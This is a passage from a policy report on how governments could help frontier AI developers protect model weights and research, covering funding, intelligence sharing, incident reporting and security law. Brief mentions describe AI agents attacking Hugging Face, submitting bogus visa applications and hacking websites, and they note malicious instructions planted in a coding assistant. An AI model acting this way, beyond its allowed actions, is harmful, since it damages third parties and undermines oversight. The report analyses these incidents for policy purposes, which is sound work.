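Research grants suit problems that no single developer will pay to solve, but a promising prototype they fund may never become a product. Nevo therefore wants publicly funded hardware research to reach at least level 5 on the nine-point scale that US agencies use to rate a technology's maturity. At that level, researchers have tested the main components together in fairly realistic conditions. A manufacturer would still have to fit the technology into a commercial chip.

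With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet if a company builds it to an agreed standard. The public pays nothing if every company fails. Donors pledged $1.5 billion this way to get pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. A secure inference site is a good candidate because the government would be a natural first customer. Rosen and Covino want the Department of Energy to buy inference computing for safety and security research in secure environments. But the government would need a reliable way to test whether a site met the standard, and no such test exists yet for SL5.

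A company also has to believe the government's promise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the White House had let the NSA keep using an advanced Anthropic model, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. Officials said the company and the government were also completing a classified contract. A developer that sees the government treat a supplier this inconsistently might hesitate to build an expensive site for government use.

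Several developers could share a secure site and split the fixed costs. If the shielded building, guards and testing cost $1 billion in total, five tenants would pay $200 million each. But a single intruder might then reach all five companies' models, and each tenant would worry about the other four spying on it. Strictly separating the tenants inside the building would reduce both risks but use up some of the savings.

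Public land can help a developer get a guarded perimeter and, in some cases, military protection from drones. In March 2026 the Army chose companies to build commercial data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to DefenseScoop. It used enhanced use leases, which let a company occupy land the Army doesn't currently need in return for rent or services. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House defence spending bill gained language in June requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military installations. Being on a base does little to stop hackers, and in a war an enemy may find it easier to justify attacking a data centre there.

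Tax relief is simple to administer, but it is hard to limit to spending that companies wouldn't have made anyway. Many US states already exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, mainly to attract construction. The developer in the earlier example would buy the $2 billion security measure only if a tax credit covered at least three-quarters of the price. If the same credit applied to $3 billion of security that companies already planned to buy, the government would give up $2.25 billion and get no extra protection.

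### What governments have funded

By late November 2026 the US government had put very little traceable money into protecting frontier developers. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of what Rosen and Covino recommend, and it must also pay for tests of what models can do. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress set aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research that year. The results so far include the draft analysis by Guo and Tomlinson and a framework for a data centre security standard, which CAISI was due to present at NIST's July workshop. The NSA's budget is secret, so these figures may understate what the government is doing.

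A bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the real need was probably closer to $100 million. He had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more money and complained, according to FedScoop, that experts can easily earn more at private companies. Even $100 million would be small compared with the other requests before Congress.

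The administration's 2027 budget request would instead cut $993 million from NIST and $707 million from CISA, the government's main civilian cyber defence agency, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. The American Security Project, by contrast, recommends giving CISA more staff and money. Congress has largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST and may do so again.

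The government has asked for far more for its own computing. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and highly secure data centres in fiscal 2027. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a figure of $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which may include the $29.5 billion. The intelligence agencies have requested another $9 billion, partly for sites that can run Nvidia's newest chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get the agencies computing capacity sooner. This money would not protect developers' own sites, though developers might eventually learn from the Pentagon's secure ones.

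Most of this money may never arrive. Congress had passed no regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and a temporary law funds the government only until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. The administration had asked for the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget measure by a simple majority. Democrats won both chambers in November, and analysts quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* think reconciliation will probably no longer be an option once the new Congress meets in January.

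The Senate Appropriations Committee has moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's defence requests into its regular bill. The priorities MeriTalk lists are missile defence, drones and munitions; AI data centres are not among them. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee objects to relying on "one-time infusions of cash alone". The objection also applies to security, because a protected site needs guards, monitoring and new tests every year.

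Politicians find it easier to promise money for using AI than for securing it. In July the US government pledged $5 billion to expand AI in publicly backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Britain has started a research programme aimed more directly at the problem. Its technology department, AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre are working together on ways to protect model weights and other sensitive assets. *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information the UK government published in January, lists eight possible research areas. They include confidential computing, monitoring of the fast networks between accelerators, and controls that stop anyone from copying weights or running an unapproved version. The call offered no funding and gave no budget for the programme. The government also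 asked industry who the likely customers for better security would be, which suggests that developers may not yet be eager to pay for it.

### The national laboratories as shared sites

The Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which design and maintain American nuclear weapons, already work closely with AI companies. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 gave the department $150 million through 2026 to develop scientific AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado. The $150 million pays for research that uses AI, but the partnerships also show what might happen if developers and the government shared secure sites.

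The government and AI developers each have something the other wants. The government's laboratories can simulate nuclear reactions and ageing materials in great detail, which produces training data that a company could not collect from the web. They also have long experience of guarding secrets. CSIS argues that their nuclear work might deter some thieves, because the United States could respond much more harshly to a break-in there than to one at an ordinary company. In return, the government can use advanced models to look for faults in its weapons or intruders in its networks.

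That harsh response is also dangerous, because a spy who wanted only commercial secrets might appear to be preparing an attack on nuclear forces, and the government could retaliate before it knew what the spy was after. The most secret weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the supporting research isn't, and an intruder looking for AI secrets there could also come across sensitive nuclear information.

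Sharing data with more partners also gives attackers more ways to reach it. The administration has proposed an American Science Cloud to give companies and universities easier access to the laboratories' data. CSIS notes that Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive information. A group like this might not need to break into Los Alamos if a less careful partner held the same data. CSIS therefore wants strict identity checks for anyone who uses the cloud, and the most sensitive data kept inside the laboratories.

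A laboratory that runs a company's model usually needs a copy of the weights. Suppose the company has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights to theft over several years, and the laboratory, which is better protected, has an independent 5 per cent chance. Moving the model to the laboratory would cut the risk to 5 per cent, but keeping a copy at both sites would raise it to 14.5 per cent. A laboratory could also keep commercial models on a separate network, away from weapons work. That would weaken the supposed deterrent, but it would also make a foreign government less likely to start a nuclear crisis by stealing a commercial model.

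### Public money for very rich companies

Many taxpayers would object to buying security for some of the richest companies. The external-cost argument only partly meets this objection. In the earlier example, security would cost the developer $2 billion and be worth $0.5 billion to it, so a grant of $1.5 billion would be just enough to change its decision. The developer would end up no richer, and the public would avoid an expected loss of $4.5 billion. If the government paid the full $2 billion, the developer would gain $0.5 billion at public expense.

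A grant is much harder to defend if the developer would have bought the measure anyway. If a theft would cost the developer $25 billion, the measure is worth $2.5 billion to it, and it needs no help. The government can't easily find out how much a company stands to lose, and a company that hopes for a grant has good reason to understate the amount.

The government could require developers to buy the measure. That would cost taxpayers little, and complying would not put a developer behind its domestic rivals, which would have to comply too. The public has no good reason to pay for protection that already exists and that large companies can afford, such as Google's guards or Microsoft's spare transformers, so a requirement is the better approach in those cases.

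But governments can't require developers to install a chip that nobody has designed. The case for public money is strongest where the results would help every developer but none would pay for them alone. That includes a small pilot site, a better-funded CAISI and much of the hardware research that Nevo and IAPS want. The case for a full-scale government site costing tens of billions is much weaker until a pilot has shown how much the security costs and who would use the site.

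### The government's own security record

Another objection is that governments protect their own secrets poorly. IAPS concedes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. Many of the records came from security clearance questionnaires. Under the draft SL5 standard, AI staff would complete a private version of the same form, so a developer that adopted the standard would hold similar information about its employees. In 2020 Russian spies got into nine federal agencies by tampering with an update to SolarWinds network management software.

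The loss most like a theft of model weights happened at the CIA, where an employee copied a collection of hacking tools and related files from an internal network in 2016. A CIA review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 17 times the size of a 2-terabyte model. The agency didn't notice until about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the material.

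An agency's security failures can also harm outsiders. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread worldwide, forcing British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The NSA did not pay for the disruption, so an agency that held a dangerous model might have too little reason to protect it, just as a company might.

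These cases are good evidence against assuming that a model becomes safe once it is in government hands. A government-owned site should have to pass the same kind of long exfiltration test as a developer's before anyone puts a frontier model inside. The cases are much weaker evidence against grants for research or testing, since a developer can benefit from those without handing over its weights. They also don't show how government security compares with that of private companies, because agencies rarely publicise the attacks they stop and the systems differed greatly, from an office network full of personnel files to a closed one at an intelligence agency.

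## How agencies and developers share intelligence and respond to attacks

A government can help protect a developer's weights without holding them. It can tell the developer who is attacking it, check new employees against secret records, test the developer's defences and arrest anyone who steals the weights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs US agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and these partnerships could include most of this help. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

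### What only a state can supply

An intelligence service can sometimes see an attack from the attacker's side by intercepting the hackers' messages, recruiting someone in their office or breaking into the machines they use. A company sees only what reaches its own network, and often can't tell whether the attacker is a criminal or a government. In January 2020 the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the way Windows checked digital signatures. Microsoft released a fix before it had seen anyone use the flaw.

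The NSA also has a reason not to disclose a flaw, since it can no longer use the flaw to spy on others once a company fixes it. Intelligence about people can be even harder to share. If only three foreign officials knew of a plan to plant a recruit at a developer, warning the developer might reveal that one of them had talked.

David Feith, a former State Department official, argued in testimony that American counterintelligence must extend to private companies that hold strategic technology. During the Cold War, the government kept most such technology in its own laboratories and military sites, which it already guarded. Today much of it is in AI companies, chip factories and commercial data centres.

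The memorandum also mentions help vetting staff. Federal law already requires an FBI criminal record check on anyone who enters the protected parts of a nuclear power station unescorted. Congress could require the same for people who handle model weights. However, a planted recruit would probably have a clean record. Intelligence files might reveal more, but they may be wrong, and the employee would have little chance to challenge them. The memorandum does not specify whether a company would get an explanation or only a yes or no.

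Government hackers can stage more realistic test attacks than most private testers, because they study hostile states closely and do similar work themselves. They are unlikely to use their best tools, since a technique that the developer's staff noticed could leak and become useless elsewhere. Passing would show that a developer could resist capable state hackers, but not necessarily a top-priority operation. Nevo's proposal for IFP would also have the NSA and CISA teach developers their methods for finding flaws in software. Some of these methods don't require source code, so a developer could use them to examine a supplier's product.

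Only a state can arrest someone or search a home. The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI's staff found the first recorder. States can occasionally arrest foreign spies too. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain jet engine secrets from GE Aviation. The company worked with the FBI to draw him to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Such cases are rare because most intelligence officers can stay in their own country.

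Governments can also disrupt attackers they can't arrest. In January 2024 the US government announced that, with a court's permission, it had deleted malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Chinese hackers were using to hide their activity. A private company that did this to other people's routers would probably be breaking the law. The hackers could still infect other routers, so an operation like this gives defenders time but doesn't end the threat.

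### What companies give in return

Agencies can do little of this without information from the developer. Investigators need copies of the affected disks and records of who logged in. Vetting employees requires their personal details, and a good test attack may require a map of the network.

The NSA offers defence contractors a free service that blocks connections to addresses attackers are known to use. It checks the lookup a computer makes to find a website's address before connecting. If a hidden program tries to contact its controller at a blocked address, the lookup fails, which gives both the company and the agency a sign of a possible intrusion. In return, the service's operators get a record of the sites the company's computers try to reach, but not of the data those computers send.

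Companies with a Pentagon contract can generally apply for this service. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so some frontier developers may have qualified already. The June memorandum envisages similar technical support for AI companies in general. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to offer voluntary threat detection to both developers and the data centres where they keep their weights. Such detection would help most against attackers who reuse known addresses, and much less against a state that sets up new ones for an important operation.

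A developer that lets an intelligence agency monitor its network may lose foreign customers, who could reasonably worry that the agency also reads their questions to the model. The developer could reduce that worry by letting the agency monitor only its research network, not customers' traffic.

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the government share intelligence with AI companies and promote more openness about what they are developing. That openness would help officials share intelligence, because they can't judge which developer most needs protection unless they know roughly what each one has built.

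### Who does what in Washington

No single US agency is responsible for protecting frontier developers. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how the June measures divided this work. Horizon places technical experts in government and was recruiting for a new fellowship when it published the guide.

| Body | What it can do for a developer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
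| NSA's AI Security Center | Share foreign intelligence, run joint test attacks, help with vetting and data centre security | Much of what it knows is secret, and some companies are wary of a spy agency |
| CAISI | Test models under voluntary agreements and develop standards | Small budget and an uncertain future role |
| CISA | Send warnings, publish guidance and coordinate with other industries | Has lost about a third of its staff |
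| FBI | Investigate intrusions and arrest suspects | Can rarely reach attackers abroad |
| Energy Department | Provide classified sites and scientific experts through its laboratories | Has no task under the June executive order |
| Treasury | Coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | Had little to do with AI before 2026 |

A developer that finds an intruder could reasonably call the FBI, CISA or the NSA. It might need all three, because their powers differ. The FBI can get a warrant to search an American server, the NSA can look for the attacker abroad, and CISA can warn thousands of other organisations.

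CISA's losses matter because the agency needs people who understand victims' systems to send useful warnings. By June it was also on its third acting director. CAISI has agreements with the developers, but the June order gives it only an advisory role, and the memorandum gives no role to its parent, the Commerce Department. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should lead the testing of models. A company may also tell CAISI things it would hesitate to tell the NSA, so weakening CAISI could reduce what the government learns.

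### The breach that OpenAI kept to itself

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and they believed the person had no known ties to a foreign government.

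OpenAI may well have been right about the intruder, but a company has limited means to check whether a private hacker is working for a state or selling secrets to one. The FBI could have compared the intruder's methods with those in other investigations, and the NSA could have searched its foreign intelligence, but OpenAI handled the matter alone.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The 2023 breach supports them on at least one point, because OpenAI's executives decided whether the theft threatened the country even though they lacked access to the relevant intelligence and had a commercial interest in the answer.

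No federal law appears to have required OpenAI to report the theft of research discussions. It was not a listed company, and state laws on data breaches mainly protect personal information. A company in that position also has reasons not to report a theft voluntarily, since its report could become evidence in a lawsuit or prompt an official to ask about its other weaknesses.

A 2015 law on sharing cyber information removes part of this risk by protecting companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as an intruder's IP address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. It does not protect them from lawsuits over the breach itself. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it for less than three months, so a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on it.

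If OpenAI had called the FBI and investigators had linked the intruder to a classified case, they could normally have explained the link only to someone with a security clearance, in a room approved for classified discussions. That person could not have told the engineers who had to fix the problem. To share such information more widely, agencies remove whatever would expose their source. The engineers might receive a list of addresses to block with no explanation, which is enough to stop a known attack but not to recognise a new one by the same group.

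The next step would be to warn other developers. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, but it is probably a weaker barrier than fear of lawsuits. The 2015 law exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats, and the US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to cause concern. Developers face a greater antitrust risk if they also discuss prices or release dates, or agree to refuse the same customer.

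Rivalry between developers is harder to overcome, because competitors can use a company's admission of a breach to win over its customers and recruits. An agency or industry body can pass on the warning without naming the victim, but there are so few frontier developers that the others may guess who it was. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Under such an agreement, each company still decides what to share.

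Prompt warnings between developers can reduce the number of break-ins that go unnoticed. Suppose an attacker uses the same method on five developers in turn, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing. If none of them warns the others, the attacker gets in unnoticed at an average of 3.5 of the five. If the first developer to notice warns the rest at once, and they can block the method, the average falls to 1.9. If the warning takes effect only after the attacker has attacked two more developers, the average is 2.9.

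A developer that warns others about an attack gains nothing directly, since the attacker has already been inside its network. Developers are therefore likely to share too few warnings, for the same reason that they underinvest in security.

### The June order and memorandum

Three days before the memorandum, Trump had signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One of its aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but most of its provisions are meant to protect government and other organisations from hackers who use AI, not to protect the developers.

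It gives the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws they find and decide which are most urgent to fix. Developers would benefit because they use much of the same software as everyone else. The list of unrepaired flaws would also make the clearinghouse a target for attackers. The clearinghouse covers only software flaws, so a developer that found an intruder reading its research would still have to report the intrusion elsewhere.

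The order also sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

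Early access could help agencies prepare for an attacker who gets the same abilities. The order requires appropriate protection against hackers and insiders, but it does not specify whether officials would use the model on the developer's servers or receive a copy of the weights. A copy would give thieves another target.

The memorandum's section on partnerships is more useful to a developer worried about espionage. It covers threat intelligence, test attacks, vetting, data centre security and research that companies can't do alone. It also lists distillation as a threat, and the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI is the clearest public sign of government work on it. The 120-day deadline for forming the partnerships passed on 3 October, but neither the agencies nor the developers appear to have announced a partnership that covers the full list.

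A company's other dealings with the government could affect the help it receives. The memorandum directs security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies bars suppliers from being able to disable AI systems that the military depends on. An agency may grant an exception of up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. Officials seem to have foreseen that they might want to keep exchanging warnings with a developer after ending its contracts.

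The public can't judge how well the voluntary framework protects the models. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the details. Officials may have good reasons to hide how they test a model for hacking abilities, but it is harder to see why a smaller developer should not know how to take part or what protection its model would receive.

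Neither the order nor the memorandum would have required OpenAI to report its 2023 breach, but they would have made it clearer whom to call. A company that already had a working relationship with the NSA might also have been more willing to ask for help.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the administration's AI strategy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to send the president its recommendations for overseeing AI (MeriTalk, 2026), which gives it until 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

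The Super Intelligence Force began work in mid-October by telling developers to report rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority and said the force is considering making it mandatory. He gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. He said developers are responsible if their AI products hack websites.

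These are harms that a developer's model does to someone else. When a spy reads a developer's research, the developer is the victim, so a reporting rule written for runaway agents might not cover the 2023 breach. The force could include both kinds of incident in one system, giving developers a single place to report, but it would need to treat them differently. The public has a strong claim to know that an AI agent has attacked a government website, but early publicity about a spy could warn the spy.

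Some incidents will expose weaknesses in a developer's controls and also harm another company, as happened when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A developer in that position may hesitate to call the authorities, because the department that investigates thefts from it could also bring charges against it.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force that includes representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its targets include foreign states that misuse AI and companies that break the law. It will coordinate investigations across the department, which should reduce the chance that two offices interfere with each other's cases. Before reporting an intrusion, a developer would still want to know whether prosecutors could use the report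 against it.

Representatives of the AI companies met government officials again in early December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies plan to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027. These commitments come from September's voluntary accord and mainly concern the safety and abilities of models, not the protection of their weights.

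Congress could also require companies to report incidents. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that a proposal for mandatory reports to Congress might attract large majorities from both parties, though he is less sure of this than of support for protecting model weights. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in January, so they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

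### Whether AI should be a critical infrastructure sector

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and communications. Each has a lead agency and formal channels for companies and officials to share information. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to add AI to the list. It bases its case on a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021.

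The test requires a sector's assets to serve a common function. ARI includes developers and their models, AI data centres, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the services that deliver models to users. These serve a common function, but the definition is very broad and also includes the communication links between AI data centres and power plants built for them. Many of these companies already belong to another sector, so a chip factory might have to deal with two lead agencies.

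Disruption of the sector must also have debilitating effects on security, the economy, or public health or safety. ARI points out that many other products depend on a few models, so a flaw in one model could affect many products. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. The survey shows that AI use is common, but it doesn't show that the government would stop working without it. Many users could switch to another developer's model or work more slowly for a while.

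ARI has stronger evidence that corrupted AI products could cause widespread damage. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because the attacker's code contained an error. The attacker changed a product built around a model rather than the model, but the case shows how many users a single change could reach.

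Theft, the loss that worries security experts most, fits the legal definition much less well. Under US law, infrastructure is critical if its "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating, but a stolen model still works for its owner. ARI could answer that a thief might use the model to disable other infrastructure, but that argument rests on the model's danger rather than the country's dependence on it.

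CISA's remaining conditions are that existing arrangements don't manage the risks and that the sector would benefit from more coordination. ARI argues fairly persuasively that both are met. No agency has clear responsibility for frontier developers, and OpenAI's silence in 2023 shows that the first victim of an attack may not pass on a useful warning to others. But the government could fix both problems by giving that responsibility to an existing agency.

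Officials have turned down similar proposals. CISA suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology) as possible sectors, but President Biden added neither when he renewed the list in 2024. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

ARI replies that regulators already oversaw much of the space industry, while nobody has comparable authority over AI, and that data poisoning and the theft of weights have no parallel elsewhere. Its answer on the bioeconomy is reasonable, but its answer on space largely misses the reason officials gave, which was that space is part of many other sectors. ARI's own case rests on the claim that the same is true of AI.

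Existing sectors already cover most of the equipment that AI depends on. Data centres and software companies belong to information technology, for which CISA is the lead agency, and power stations belong to energy. Others argue that AI is therefore already covered, but this arrangement doesn't ensure that anyone at CISA concentrates on model weights or research secrets.

A subsector could fill that gap without a new sector. In January 2017 the government made election systems a subsector of the government facilities sector, and election officials soon had their own council and a centre for sharing warnings. In 2025 the government stopped funding that centre. A designation can therefore create useful channels quickly, but it does not guarantee continued funding.

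### What designation would change

ARI wants the new lead agency to work with companies on security standards and to identify the few companies whose failure would do the most harm. Intelligence agencies would assess the risks to AI and share their findings with industry where the law allows. The lead agency could also help secure scarce supplies, for instance through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put urgent orders ahead of others. These measures alone would not give developers money or staff with security clearances. If CISA became the lead agency, it would have to do this work with a third fewer people unless Congress increased its budget.

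Designation would also bring AI companies under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Companies covered by the law must tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty does not take effect until CISA completes a detailed rule, and the agency missed the law's October 2025 deadline.

The law protects companies that comply by barring the use of their reports as evidence in lawsuits, although the underlying facts remain open to investigation. This protection would remove one reason for a company to stay silent after a breach like OpenAI's.

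AI developers might have to report cyber incidents even without a new critical infrastructure sector for AI. CISA's 2024 draft rule covers any company in an existing sector if it is too large to count as a small business, and a frontier developer could well count as part of the information technology sector. CISA could settle the question by naming developers in the final rule, which would be simpler than creating a sector.

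The rule might not have covered the 2023 breach. OpenAI could have argued that losing the contents of a discussion forum was not a substantial incident, because its models and services were unaffected. A rule meant to protect research secrets would have to list them along with weights and checkpoints. It would also need a reporting threshold, since a large company faces attempted intrusions every day and CISA could not usefully read a report on each one.

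### How Britain's National Cyber Security Centre works with companies

Companies in Britain have a more obvious place to call, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, but it also does much of the work that CISA does in the United States. It advises companies, helps them after serious attacks and can draw on secret intelligence without asking another agency. However, the police and the National Crime Agency make arrests, and a branch of MI5 advises on staff vetting and physical security.

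The NCSC's free Early Warning service alerts a company if its sources show signs of an intruder on the company's network. The company registers only its internet addresses and domain names, which reveals much less than letting an agency monitor its traffic. The NCSC also brings in company staff to work with it part time after security vetting. This gives those companies someone who understands their systems and can hear a classified warning, though the rules on secrecy still apply.

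The centre has also tried to address companies' fear of regulators. Under a 2023 agreement with the Information Commissioner, who can fine companies for losing personal data, the centre will not pass on what a company tells it about an incident without the company's consent. An American developer that calls the FBI has no such promise from the Justice Department as a whole.

Under CBEST, a Bank of England scheme, approved private testers attack a bank's live systems with methods based on intelligence about real attackers. No public scheme appears to do the same for AI developers. A similar scheme would suit them well, since the testers could learn how hostile states behave without using the government's secret tools.

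The NCSC can do less to protect model weights and research because most frontier developers are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California, and the NCSC can't investigate an intrusion into a server in Texas, so it works partly through allies. In November 2023, the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, with the support of agencies from 18 countries.

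Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation covers the buildings but not a developer's models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators of large data centres to notify the NCSC of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. An incident like the 2023 breach at OpenAI might not qualify, because the intruder entered a messaging system rather than a data centre.

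Cooperation with Washington may also depend on the unpublished American framework. Conner lists it as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British officials could lose the chance to test new American models before release, which would leave them less time to warn British companies about the attacks those models make possible.

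## Security rules and the conditions attached to government help

A developer can turn down almost all the help that agencies offer. To make protection mandatory, a government can pass a general law, write security terms into its contracts, require licenses for exports to foreign sites or attach conditions to public money. The table compares the main examples as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | Main penalty |
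|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer the most capable general models in the EU | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with very large training runs and revenue above $500 million | A published account of how they secure unreleased weights, which they must follow | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
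| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same account | An office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Operators of larger data centres | Appropriate and proportionate measures | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Up to £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover |
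| US defence contracts | Companies that sell to the Pentagon | The security terms of the contract | The Pentagon and outside assessors | Loss of the contract; damages for false claims |
| US chip export rules | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | Checks on who uses the chips | Commerce Department | Fines, prison or loss of supply |
| Conditions on public money or land | Companies that accept it | Whatever the agreement specifies | The agency that provides it | Repayment or loss of the lease |

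### Laws for large developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Developers of the most capable models must provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the Act does not define "adequate". It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A code of practice published in July 2025 adds some detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their defences should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. A draft from March 2025 had set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final code describes roughly the same attackers but drops the label. Its measures include encrypted storage, background checks, outside security reviews and a register of every device that holds weights.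 A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. That month it requested information about developers' security. Written answers can show what defences a developer claims to have, but not whether they work. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research might have no duty under the Act to protect it.

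California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies from the start of any training run that will use more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer must publish a framework describing how it stops insiders and outsiders from taking or altering its unreleased model weights. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that published a weak framework and followed it would comply. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The security duties in both laws concern weights, so a company that failed to stop a spy from recording its research meetings would not necessarily have breached either.

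The fines are small compared with the cost of strong security. In the earlier example, a $2 billion measure was worth only $0.5 billion to the developer, so only an expected fine of more than $1.5 billion would change its decision. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would amount to an expected fine of $1.5 billion only if the company had an annual turnover of at least $50 billion and was certain to be fined the maximum. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is a much stronger threat.

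Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which gave operators closer contact with officials but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would add duties for data centres of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the owner is the only user. A developer renting space in one of these data centres would benefit from better guards and backup power, but the duties would not require the developer to protect its own accounts or model weights.

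### Contracts, licences and public money

Procurement terms bind only companies that want government contracts, but a government can tailor them to what it is buying. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must cover theft, tampering, suppliers and staff, and give priority to the most capable systems. The act lets the Pentagon decide how much protection to require.

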